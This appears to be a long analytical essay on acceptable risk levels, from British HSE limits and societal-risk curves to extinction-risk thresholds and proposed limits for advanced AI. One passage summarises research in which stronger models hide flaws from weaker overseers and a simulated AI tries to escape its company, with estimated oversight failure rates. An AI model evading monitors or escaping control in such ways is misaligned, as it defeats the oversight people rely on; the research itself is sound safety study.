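HSE based its limits for workers and its one-in-a-million yearly risk of death on comparisons with risks people already face, and American regulators did the same for their reactor goals. Such comparisons help ordinary people judge a very small probability, but accepting one risk doesn't commit anyone to accepting another of the same size. A rock climber may accept the risk of climbing because they chose it, enjoy it and can turn back, yet reject an equal risk without those features. HSE acknowledges that people dislike some hazards more than others and that the same yearly risk can mean different things to them.

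A comparison can also go out of date. HSE likened its limit for the public to the risk of dying in traffic at a time when more than 5,000 people a year died on British roads. About 1,600 a year die now, an average risk near one in 40,000, but the limit is still one in 10,000.

Regulators can copy risk limits from one hazard to another instead of starting again each time. HSE applied its nuclear framework to other industries, and American agencies used a one-in-a-million risk level for drug residues and later for polluted soil. But regulators may copy a figure without the reasons behind it. HSE warned that the limits for nuclear risks do not automatically suit other industries, because hazards differ and people accept some more readily than others.

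When HSE advises on building near chemical plants, it uses an upper risk limit of 10 in a million a year for new housing, compared with 100 in a million for people who already live near a plant. The stricter limit also covers less severe harm, since it counts any dangerous dose of heat, blast or toxic gas, even if the person survives. HSE can be stricter about new housing because refusing planning permission costs relatively little, whereas making an existing plant safer may be very expensive. By the same reasoning, a company could face a lower risk limit for a robot it has not yet deployed than for one that a city already depends on.

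Cost-benefit analysis accounts for such differences directly. Economists value safety by observing what people pay to avoid danger or how much extra pay they accept to face it, or by asking them in surveys. The results vary widely. The Department of Transport chose £500,000 in 1987 prices, from the bottom of the range, partly to avoid a sudden change from earlier values. In 2001, HSE doubled the usual value for cancer deaths because it believed people would pay more to avoid them. Some researchers have since argued for a general value around ten times the official one, which would raise the benefit in the chemical plant example to about £5.4 million before any disproportion factor.

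Cost-benefit analysis alone could also justify a severe risk to a few people if the activity benefited enough others. HSE therefore combines it with two other principles, equity and technology. The upper limits reflect equity, the idea that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection. Below those limits, decisions depend mostly on costs and benefits. In all three regions, good practice sets a minimum standard of technology. HSE also rejects using equity or technology alone, because strict equity can lead to decisions based on unrealistic worst cases. Always demanding the best technology would require furniture factories to be as clean as medicine factories.

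### Arbitrary or misapplied?

Critics can fairly call many of these figures arbitrary. The FDA's final rule permitted a hundred times more risk than its proposal, although the agency had not found that cancer was less harmful, and aircraft regulators guessed the number of dangerous failures. HSE replies that its limits are guidelines to be applied with common sense. It says it derived the upper limits for the activities that are hardest to control, and that most British industries do much better.

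This is a reasonable defence when an industry has decades of good practice that keep its risks well below the limit. It is less reassuring for a new technology. If nobody yet knows which precautions work, the upper limit may be the only definite standard. Whether the technology goes ahead could then depend on a rough figure that hardly mattered for a mature industry.

A separate complaint is that regulators and companies apply sensible figures in the wrong way. Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), a report to the British government, argues that ALARP has become a ratchet, with the nuclear industry paying for ever smaller reductions in risk. ONR has nine numerical targets, each with an upper level that a new plant should meet and a lower level, called an objective, below which inspectors do not usually press for more. To set the objective for people near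 a plant, it starts from HSE's one in a million a year and assumes that each sievert of radiation adds a 5% risk of fatal cancer. This gives

0.000001 / 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts, a year.

The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. The Taskforce therefore considers the objective far too strict. It describes a reactor design to which engineers added expensive air filters that cut emissions by a ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. An inspector also questioned the position of the design's fuel pool, and one suggested alternative needed a 230-metre ramp. The regulators eventually accepted the original layout.

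The comparison with natural radiation is weaker evidence for the Taskforce's complaint than the cases of wasted effort, because those cases concern what each precaution achieved for its price. By ONR's formula, a dose of 2.7 millisieverts carries a yearly risk of about one in 7,400, which is above HSE's upper limit for the public. People put up with that dose largely because they can't avoid it, so they might not tolerate a large fraction of it from a power station. Some scientists doubt that very small doses are as harmful as the formula assumes, but the Taskforce reports that international radiation experts still support the formula as the best tool available.

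Defenders of the objectives say that they only mark the point where inspectors should stop asking for more. The Taskforce answers that ONR also describes them as reflecting modern standards and expectations, so companies treat them as targets. Many companies would rather add a precaution than argue with the regulator. HSE's guidance lists the idea that ALARP means continually raising standards as a fallacy, so the critics and the regulator agree on that principle but disagree about what happens in practice.

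The Taskforce recommended that the government define tolerable risk for the nuclear industry. Risks in the broadly acceptable region would normally count as ALARP, which would turn one in a million from a guideline for inspectors into something close to a legal safe level. The Taskforce also wanted to replace the gross disproportion test with a proportionality test. A judge had already called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the wording of the law, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. In the chemical plant example, dropping the factor of 10 would reduce the most the operator might have to spend from £5.4 million to somewhere nearer £540,000.

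In March 2026, the government accepted all 47 of the Taskforce's recommendations in principle, although Minhinick (2026) notes in *Building our nuclear nation* that the government will carry out some of them differently. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the government planned to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and to appoint an expert panel on tolerability, which would report by June 2026. ONR has been revising the principles that contain its numerical targets, and 39 Essex Chambers expects the final version in December 2026 (*The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, 2026).

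## How small must the probability be when the harm could be global?

Suppose that some event would kill all 8 billion people on Earth and has a probability of one in a million a year. Everyone then faces exactly the individual risk that HSE treats as broadly acceptable, but the expected number of deaths is

0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 a year.

Separate accidents that gave everyone the same individual risk would kill about 8,000 people every year. The global event would almost certainly not happen in any given century, but if it did, it would kill everyone at once. A limit on individual risk treats the two cases as equal because it applies to each person separately.

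### Societal risk

To tell such cases apart, regulators also look at societal risk, the yearly chance that a single event kills many people. They usually present it as an F-N curve. *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), a survey by Sandia National Laboratories for the US Federal Railroad Administration, explains the method. Analysts list the possible accidents at a site and estimate how often each would happen and how many people it would kill. For every number N, they add up the frequencies of all accidents with N or more deaths to get F. They then plot F against N on logarithmic axes and compare the curve with a line that gives the highest frequency the regulator permits.

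A hypothetical chemical plant has three possible accidents. One would kill 5 people and has a yearly frequency of 1 in 10,000, another would kill 20 (1 in 100,000), and the third would kill 200 (1 in a million). The yearly frequency of accidents with 20 or more deaths is the sum of the last two, 1.1 × 10^-5. An American standard for liquefied natural gas sites sets its upper limit at 10^-3/N for accidents with N or more deaths. This allows 5 × 10^-5 for 20 deaths, so the plant passes, as it does at 5 and 200 deaths. The Dutch limit for hazardous sites is 10^-3/N², which allows only 2.5 × 10^-6 for 20 deaths. The plant exceeds that limit by a factor of more than four, and it exceeds the limit for 200 deaths by a factor of 40.

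The American line has a slope of −1, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, and F × N stays at 0.001 expected deaths a year. The Dutch line has a slope of −2, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer, and the permitted expected deaths fall as accidents get bigger. Specialists usually call a slope of −1 neutral about scale and a slope of −2 averse to large accidents, although the International Maritime Organization recommends −1 for ships to express risk aversion.

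A steeper slope reflects how people react to disasters. According to the Federal Railroad Administration, the public considers one crash that kills ten people worse than ten crashes that kill one person each. But a regulator who applied a slope of −2 consistently would have to consider one accident with 100 deaths as bad as 10,000 accidents with one death each, which is hard to defend to the families of the 10,000. A steep slope is easier to defend for extinction, which would destroy more than the lives of the people who die in it.

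### How much national limits differ

Many regulators have settled on one in a million a year for individual risk, but their limits on societal risk vary much more (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). The table lists the upper limits in the American survey for accidents with 1,000 or more deaths.

| Upper limit | Formula | Highest yearly frequency for 1,000 deaths | Larger accidents |
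|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, transport of dangerous goods | 10^-1/N | 10^-4 | Same formula |
| United States, natural gas standard | 10^-3/N | 10^-6 | Same formula |
| Hong Kong, hazardous sites | 10^-3/N | 10^-6 | Forbidden |
| Belgium, hazardous sites | 10^-2/N² | 10^-8 | Forbidden |
| Netherlands, hazardous sites | 10^-3/N² | 10^-9 | Same formula |
| Switzerland, hazardous sites and road tunnels | 10^-3/N² | 10^-9 | Line ends at 10,000 deaths |

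The strictest of these limits is 100,000 times lower than the most lenient. Some countries also set a lower limit, below which they treat the risk as negligible. For 1,000 deaths it ranges from 10^-7 in the British transport rules to 10^-11 in Switzerland. (Koessler and colleagues give the British figure as 10^-6, but the formula, 10^-4/N, gives 10^-7.)

Part of the difference comes from what each limit covers. The British transport limit applies to a community near a road, railway or port, while the Swiss limit applies to 100 metres of road tunnel. The Dutch have a separate transport limit, which applies only to the most dangerous kilometre of a route. The Federal Railroad Administration's researchers recommend a single limit for the whole route instead of a limit per kilometre. With a limit per kilometre, a long route could pass while a short one with the same expected number of deaths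 failed.

If a government allowed each laboratory a 10^-12 yearly chance of causing human extinction, a thousand laboratories could together create a yearly risk of 10^-9. The limit would therefore have to apply to the combined risk from all laboratories, including those abroad, since people in every country would die.

### Two official limits extended to 8 billion deaths

HSE based its limit for accidents with 50 or more deaths, one in 5,000 a year, on a decision about a cluster of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. The British government studied the risk from the plants in the 1970s and 1980s. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. HSE says that the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may be wrong even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Its guide for major chemical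 sites adds that inspectors did not force operators to reduce purely societal risks.

Human extinction lies far outside this range, so extending the limit to 8 billion deaths only illustrates what the same reasoning would imply. With a slope of −1, the highest permitted frequency is

(1/5,000) × (50 / 8,000,000,000) = 1.25 × 10^-12 a year.

The Dutch limit of 10^-3/N², which is the same as 10^-5/n² for accidents with 10n deaths, gives

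10^-3 / (8,000,000,000)² = 1.6 × 10^-23 a year.

The Earth will probably support life for about another billion years. Over that time, the British figure adds up to a chance of 1 in 800 and the Dutch figure to about 1 in 64 trillion.

The two results differ by a factor of 80 billion, mostly because of the slope. For 50 deaths, the limits differ by only a factor of 500. A Dutch official who chose a slope of −2 was deciding how much worse it is for a whole street of people to die than a single household, and had no reason to consider what that slope would imply for all of humanity. The extended figures therefore carry little authority. They do show that anyone who applies the ordinary rules to a global catastrophe has to accept a yearly limit of around one in a trillion or less, unless they value each life less when more people die.

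### Three in a million

Scientists have had to consider the risk of destroying the world at least twice. During the Second World War, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether a nuclear explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, recounts a 1959 magazine interview with Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project. Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and that it came out slightly lower.

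The physicists' written analysis gave strong reasons to think the atmosphere could not burn, but contained no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, later suggested that Compton had made up the number and that it was far too large. If Compton meant it, he was prepared to accept about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people. The magazine's readers do not seem to have objected.

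### The collider reports

The second case was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started up in 2000 to smash gold nuclei together. Some people worried that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle of strange matter with a negative charge. Such a particle would attract ordinary nuclei, fuse with them and grow until it consumed the Earth. For this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable, negatively charged strangelets would have to exist, and the collisions would have to produce them. Physicists had convincing theoretical arguments against all three.

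Two groups of physicists also looked for evidence that did not depend entirely on theory. Cosmic rays have been producing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. Wit Busza and three colleagues used the Moon's survival to derive upper limits on the risk posed by ten years of experiments. Arnon Dar and colleagues derived theirs from how often astronomers see stars explode. Kent multiplied such limits by the world population at the time, 6 billion, to find how many expected deaths they allow.

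| Source of the limit | Highest probability of catastrophe in ten years | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Busza and colleagues, first version, most cautious assumptions | 10^-4 | 600,000 |
| Busza and colleagues, revised version, most cautious assumptions | 10^-5 | 60,000 |
| Busza and colleagues, revised version, intermediate assumptions | 2 × 10^-6 | 12,000 |
| Dar and colleagues, rapid destruction of the Earth | 2 × 10^-8 | 120 |
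| Busza and colleagues, revised version, least cautious assumptions | 2 × 10^-11 | 0.12 |

These are upper limits, and the true risk may well be zero. But both groups first presented the limits as reassuring in themselves. Busza and colleagues wrote that even 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues said it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. If the risk were equal to their limit, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be 63%.

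After Kent criticized these statements, Busza and colleagues removed the reassuring language. In the revised paper, they wrote that they were not trying to decide what limit would be acceptable and that they considered the theoretical arguments sufficient on their own. Kent accepts the revision as a scientific correction. He objects, however, that Brookhaven did not, as far as he knows, ask the government to reconsider its approval, which had rested partly on the first version, and that Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003.

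Kent later suggested how the mistake might have happened. If a catastrophe at the collider were nearly certain, cosmic rays would have created at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving them would be about e^(−10,000). That tiny number makes the collider seem overwhelmingly safe, but if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon falls to one, and the Moon's chance of surviving rises to e^(−1), or 37%. The Moon's survival is therefore strong evidence against a large risk but hardly any against one this small. To be 95% confident, the physicists would have needed to rule out an expected number of three dangerous strangelets, which would have made all their limits from the Moon three times weaker.

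### From nuclear waste to 10^-15

Álvaro De Rújula, who led a safety panel at the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent defends the calculation with two principles. The first is that people are normally averse to risk, so a gamble with lives is at least as bad as losing the average number of lives for certain. The second is that losing N lives is at least N times as bad as losing one. A probability of 2 × 10^-8 of killing 6 billion people is then at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. Kent thinks no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill that many, and guesses that most people would put the acceptable number somewhere below ten.

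This test uses an intuition about one experiment. For a general standard, Kent turns to British policy on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators to keep reducing the risk from a disposal site until it was below 10^-6 a year for the people most exposed. An accident at such a site would typically kill fewer than ten people, so Kent takes five as an example. The policy then aims for no more than 5 × 10^-6 expected deaths a year. If the accident would instead kill 6 billion people, the same number of expected deaths corresponds to a probability of

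(10^-6 × 5) / (6 × 10^9) ≈ 10^-15 a year.

Kent concludes that an acceptable risk should be well below this figure.

That is more than a thousand times stricter than the extended HSE limit. Both calculations count every death equally, but they start from different kinds of threshold. HSE's 50-death limit, which allows 0.01 expected deaths a year, is the most risk that people should ever have to tolerate. The waste policy sets the level at which an operator may stop making improvements. A regulator could use both, with 10^-12 as the upper limit and 10^-15 as the level at which the duty to reduce risk further becomes less pressing.

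Some officials at CERN and Brookhaven preferred to compare the collider with natural dangers. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might wipe out humanity, which suggests a natural extinction risk of 10^-8 to 10^-9 a year. Under the "asteroid test", an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than that or, in a stricter version, much smaller. At today's population, a risk of 10^-9 a year would mean eight expected deaths a year. Kent replies that a natural danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent could not justify the deaths by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes. Asteroids are also a poor standard because people may be able to deflect them.

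The asteroid test is still useful for checking priorities. A world protects itself badly if it spends heavily to reduce an artificial risk from 10^-12 to 10^-15 while neglecting a natural risk at least a thousand times larger than either. But this is only an argument about where to spend money first, and it doesn't give a collider's owner the right to impose a risk on everyone else.

### Who decides?

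Brookhaven's managers judged the safety of their own experiment, as American law allowed. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, contrasts this with how federal agencies treat private companies. The Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency often act when a company's product has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. The Department of Energy went ahead with the collider even though, under one of the models in its laboratory's report, the upper bound on the probability of destroying the Earth was 1 in 10,000.

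Citizens who objected had little chance in court. The federal government is immune from most lawsuits unless it agrees to be sued. The main law that waives this immunity allows compensation only after the damage is done, which would help no one after a global catastrophe. Johnson argues that scientists and agencies tend to misjudge the dangers of projects they want to pursue, and that judges should hear such cases without deferring to the agency. Kent proposes agreeing on acceptable limits before anyone plans a particular experiment and involving experts who have no stake in it. A limit fixed in advance would have made it harder for the physicists to consider 1 in 10,000 comfortable.

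### Future generations

Counting only people who are alive today leaves out everyone who would have lived later. Kent makes a rough estimate of their number. If 10 billion people live at any one time, each for 100 years, and humanity lasts for another billion years, then

10^10 × 10^9 / 10^2 = 10^17

people have yet to live. This is about 10 million times the present population, so giving their lives equal weight lowers the limit from 10^-15 to 10^-22 a year. Kent notes that the radiation board also wanted people in the future to have at least as much protection as people today.

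The step is more controversial than it looks, because the board was thinking of people who will exist and might be exposed to buried waste, whereas extinction would prevent people from existing at all. Kent concedes that it is unclear who would suffer that loss. Anyone who thinks that killing everyone would be only slightly worse than killing almost everyone and leaving a habitable planet has no reason to require a probability below 10^-15.

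Tonn (2009), in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, derives limits on extinction risk from three criteria based on duties instead of a count of lives. The fairness criterion concerns what the present generation owes to later ones as a matter of justice. The unfinished business criterion concerns projects humanity has begun and not completed. The maintaining options criterion requires people today to leave their successors free to choose their own path. Each criterion gives a limit at or below 10^-20.

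Knutzen (2023) notes in *Unfinished Business* that people started to abolish legally entrenched social hierarchies barely 200 years ago, discovered relativity and quantum mechanics about 100 years ago, and decoded the human genome about 20 years ago. On this view, extinction in the near future would be bad partly because it would cut humanity off so soon after it had started these projects. This argument can appeal to someone who feels no obligation to produce more people.

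A duty to leave options open is a reason to worry about extinction, but it doesn't lead naturally to a particular number. It is equally compatible with a limit of 10^-12 or 10^-20, and choosing between them requires further assumptions, such as how long humanity could last or how much risk earlier generations ran. If Tonn's limit of 10^-20 is read as a yearly probability, it matches the waste policy's 5 × 10^-6 expected deaths only if the event costs 5 × 10^14 lives, which is more than 60,000 times the present population. Justifying Tonn's figure by counting lives would therefore require giving future people most of the weight. *Medicine, Futures, and the Prevention of Human Extinction* (Tonn and Tonn, 2025) restates several duties to later generations, including the duty to keep their options open, without attaching a number to them.

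### Samples from Mars

Space agencies use a numerical limit for one possible global hazard. A mission that brought rock back from Mars might, in principle, also bring back living organisms. In 2012 the European Science Foundation advised that the probability of releasing even one unsterilized particle from such a mission should be below one in a million.

This looks at least 100 trillion times more lenient than Tonn's limit, but it applies to a much earlier event. For a release to end in catastrophe, the particle would have to contain something alive, which would have to survive on Earth, spread around the world and cause severe harm. The chance of catastrophe is

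P(release) × P(catastrophe if a release happens).

If the probability of release is 10^-6 and fewer than one release in a million would be catastrophic, the mission's probability of causing a catastrophe is below 10^-12. Engineers can estimate the probability of release by studying how containers, seals and parachutes fail, so a limit on it gives them something they can design for. Nobody can confidently calculate the probability that a release would be catastrophic, because nobody knows whether Mars has life. A limit on release therefore leaves this more important half of the calculation to biologists' judgement.

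### Does the risk of ruin call for zero tolerance?

Some people think that no probability of global ruin is low enough. The statistician and essayist Nassim Taleb and several colleagues, for example, have argued that societies should not weigh ruin against benefits as they would other harms, because people who keep taking a risk of ruin are eventually ruined. Johnson emphasizes that the harm would be final. The common law generally lets people keep dangerous things on their land as long as they pay for any damage, but nobody can pay for a global catastrophe or learn from it how to prevent the next one.

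Regulators have accepted parts of this reasoning. Hong Kong and Belgium forbid any site where an accident could kill more than 1,000 people, however unlikely the accident is. HSE believes that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk at any probability, although it doesn't list them.

Repetition is a better argument for limiting total risk than for requiring zero risk. A constant yearly risk makes ruin certain only over unlimited time, and the Earth will not remain habitable forever. A risk of 10^-12 a year adds up to one in a thousand over a billion years. The number of activities may matter more than the number of years. Johnson expects government laboratories to undertake more and more large experiments, and a limit on the risk of each one does not stop their combined risk from growing.

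If the argument is instead that extinction is infinitely bad, then any reduction in its probability, even from 10^-20 to 10^-21, would be worth more than every hospital and school in the world. Few advocates of zero tolerance would accept that. Those who did would still need to minimize the total probability of extinction from all causes, which could require taking some risks. Suppose a system for deflecting asteroids had a 10^-12 yearly chance of causing extinction but prevented 1% of a natural yearly risk of 10^-9. It would remove ten times as much risk as it added, but a rule of zero tolerance for artificial risks would forbid it.

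More ordinary technologies can reduce risk in the same way. HSE observes that electricity kills people every year but saves many more by powering lights, heating and life-support machines. Kent acknowledges that a collider might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and that the chance of this need not be small compared with 10^-15. The collider could also lead to a discovery with terrible uses. Such remote benefits can offset a remote risk only if there is some reason to expect new knowledge to do more good than harm. An operator who relies on them has to argue that the risk is worth taking, which is different from telling the public that it is negligible.

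There is also the practical objection that nobody can show that a risk is zero. The Federal Railroad Administration reports that many analysts therefore avoid an outright ban on very large accidents and let the permitted frequency keep falling as the number of deaths rises. Current theory implies that the collider's risk of causing a strangelet catastrophe is zero, but physicists cannot be completely sure of the theory. If they had to prove that the risk was zero, they could never run a new experiment. The objection doesn't justify keeping a risk that people could easily remove. A laboratory doesn't need a proof to eliminate the risk from a dangerous device, because it can choose never to build the device.

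Setting a very small risk limit raises nearly the same difficulty as setting it at zero. Kent responds to the complaint that such standards are "impossibly Utopian" and would halt progress by saying that people should try to meet them before giving up. Brookhaven could have supported more theoretical research and run cautious preliminary experiments before using the collider at full power, which would almost certainly have lowered the published upper bounds on the risk. Kent accepts that people would have to reconsider a policy if it proved impossible to apply consistently, but he says those who predict this should first name the activities it would stop.

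This is a good answer for limits that research can help to meet, but a much weaker one for the strictest figures. To meet a limit of 10^-23, physicists would have to be more certain that their argument contained no mistake than anyone has ever been about a scientific argument. Such a limit would effectively ban any activity if someone could describe a way for it to cause extinction that the evidence did not completely rule out. A government that wanted such a ban would do better to declare it openly and name the activities, as Hong Kong and Belgium do when they rule out sites that could kill more than 1,000 people.

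## What risk levels have been proposed or adopted for advanced AI?

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, has proposed the best-known limit on the risk of human extinction from AI. In December 2025 he gave pre-trial testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he testified that humanity would accept a risk closer to 1 in 100 million per year, no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers. This is another version of the "asteroid test", and Kent's objection applies to it too.

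Russell's *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) also argues from nuclear power that if people accept a yearly meltdown risk of one in ten million, the acceptable risk of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* reports a version of the argument that starts from a meltdown risk of one in a million and still arrives at one in 100 million. Official limits can be much looser than either starting point. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites an American limit of one in 10,000 a year for reactor core damage. If Russell had started from that limit and still required extinction to be 10 to 100 times less likely than a meltdown, his limit would have been between one in 100,000 and one in a million, so his figure depends more on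 his asteroid comparison than on reactor limits.

A factor of 10 to 100 is also small compared with the difference in harm. Suppose a meltdown killed 1,000 people. A limit of 1 in 10 million a year would then allow 0.0001 expected deaths a year, while a limit of 1 in 100 million a year on the risk of killing 8 billion people would allow 80. Russell's limit is strict by the AI industry's standards but lenient compared with those of Kent and Tonn.

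Russell concludes that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. The same article gives three executives' estimates of the chance that AI causes catastrophic harm to humanity: 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20% from Musk and 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google. None of these is a yearly figure. Russell's multiples correspond to a yearly risk of one in 1,000, or Pichai's 10% spread evenly over a century. If the same 10% fell within the next ten years, the multiples would be about ten times larger.

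In NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell says he wants governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence and make developers prove that they meet it. He had already called for developers to provide this proof in a 2023 statement to the US Senate. He acknowledges that nobody has a reliable way to calculate the risk of extinction, partly because nobody understands how the systems work, but under his proposal that ignorance would count against the developer.

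### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-wrote the Engels paper, wants companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent AI before they build one. He argues in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* that it isn't enough for them to feel good about it. Engels and colleagues call this probability the Compton constant, after Compton's supposed estimate of the chance that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

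The precedent is unreliable. Engels and colleagues call the story apocryphal and give the figure as 3 × 10^-5, or 30 in a million. Even accounts of the 1959 interview written up by the novelist Pearl Buck differ. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives three in a million, as Kent does, whereas Horgan (2015), in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives "slightly less" than one in three million. The largest of these figures is about 90 times the smallest.

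Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical division, said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there was no chance of igniting the atmosphere. He told Horgan that he had found the reaction incredibly unlikely in 1942, that later calculations by Emil Konopinski settled the question, and that Compton had seen neither piece of work. If Bethe was right, the physicists went ahead because they thought the catastrophe was impossible, not because its calculated probability fell below a limit. The episode is a poor precedent for accepting a three-in-a-million risk, though it is a good one for checking the risk before a test.

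To get closer to a real estimate, Engels and colleagues had AI models play games in which a weaker model tries to oversee a stronger one. In one game, the stronger model hides a flaw in a computer program and the weaker one looks for it. In another, a simulated AI tries to escape from its company. The researchers rated the models with the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent has about a one in eleven chance of winning. They then considered a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

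For a 400-point gap in general ability, the best chain succeeded in an estimated 51.7% of debates, 13.5% of games of Mafia (a party game about spotting a liar), 10.0% of the hidden-flaw games and 9.4% of the escapes. A judge who picked sides at random would succeed in 50% of the debates. Tegmark has put the chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity at 90%, close to the failure rate in three of these four games. But the researchers had assigned the stronger models their roles, and role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. Engels and colleagues claim only that applying the same method to realistic settings would estimate the Compton constant.

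They also point out that the constant covers a single attempt at oversight. If companies make such an attempt at regular intervals τ, and each has a probability p of ending in permanent loss of control, the time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half is

τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p).

With one attempt a month and a p of 1%, this is less than six years, by the same arithmetic as for a guarantee that an operator keeps renewing. Tegmark and his co-authors do not propose a maximum p.

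### How much risk could the benefits justify?

Russell's limit does not account for what people would gain from AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, weighs these gains against the risk of extinction. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% risk of extinction each year. Society chooses how long to use AI, and stopping ends both the growth and the risk.

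Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk and u(c) the utility, or well-being, that a person gets from consumption c. After T years, expected utility is

e^(−δT) × u(c), where c has grown by a factor of e^(gT).

Continuing for a little longer is worthwhile as long as

g/δ > u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

The right-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States it is about 6, judging by what people pay to avoid small risks of death. The left-hand side is 10%/1% = 10, so society should start using AI. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the right-hand side rises, and society should stop using AI when that side reaches 10.

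How soon that happens depends on γ, the curvature of utility. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, while if γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| Curvature (γ) | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Economists disagree about the curvature, and changing it alone moves the acceptable risk from one in three to one in fifty. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, g/δ would be 5, and society should never start, whatever the curvature.

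If γ is 2 or more, utility has an upper limit, so even unlimited wealth justifies only a limited risk. On the same assumptions, infinite consumption would justify a one-off risk of at most one in seven if γ is 2.

Longer lives have no such ceiling. Suppose AI halved the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, and people discounted the future by 1% a year. A person's expected lifetime utility is proportional to 1/(discount rate + death rate), so it would rise by a third, from 1/0.02 to 1/0.015. That would justify a 25% risk of extinction even if nobody became any richer. The acceptable risk is this high because everyone in this version of the model already faces death, like a patient with a fatal disease who may sensibly accept a dangerous operation.

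The model assumes that society knows the risk, which it doesn't, and that the only choice is between using AI and stopping. If ten years of safety research could cut the risk from 4% to 1%, waiting might be better than either. The simple version also leaves out future generations. Including them would not necessarily lower the risk worth accepting for economic growth, because they would share the gains. But it would weaken the case for accepting risk in exchange for longer lives, since people born later would otherwise have taken the place of those who died.

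A more basic objection is that the model calculates what a typical person would choose, whereas a company would be imposing the risk on everyone. A yearly extinction risk of 1% is 100 times HSE's upper limit for a member of the public, and benefits do not normally justify exceeding that limit. Jones's figures can show that a ban would mean giving up benefits, but not that anyone has consented to a 4% risk of extinction.

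Surveys suggest that many people have not. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, published a poll of 2,000 American adults. In it, 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. "Proven safe" doesn't specify how much risk may remain, so the poll can't settle whether to adopt Russell's limit or a looser one.

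### Risk, capability and compute

Most rules for AI set limits on something easier to measure than the probability of harm. Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model. A capability threshold is something dangerous a model can do, such as giving a novice working instructions for a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, like those for aircraft and reactors.

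Training compute is easy to measure, even before training begins, but it is only loosely related to danger. Koessler and colleagues would use it to select models for closer inspection. Capabilities are a better guide, and developers can test for them, but the harm also depends on who can use the model, how many of those users want to hurt people, and how well society can defend itself. Unlike compute and capability thresholds, a risk threshold is defined directly in terms of harm.

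Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. Suppose a government allows an AI model to add at most 0.01 percentage points to the yearly risk of a successful biological attack. Analysts expect 20 groups a year to attempt an attack, and estimate that a model able to solve laboratory problems would raise each group's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. The model would then add about 2 percentage points to the yearly risk, which is 200 times the limit. The ability to solve laboratory problems therefore becomes a capability threshold, and a developer whose model reaches it must add safeguards that cut the added risk at least 200-fold.

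Working backwards from risk has several advantages. A company that sets capability thresholds by intuition may be far stricter about hacking than about biology without realizing it. Using a common measure, such as expected deaths, would reveal the difference. Developers also remain free to find cheaper or better safeguards. Finally, fixing a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after it has seen the estimate.

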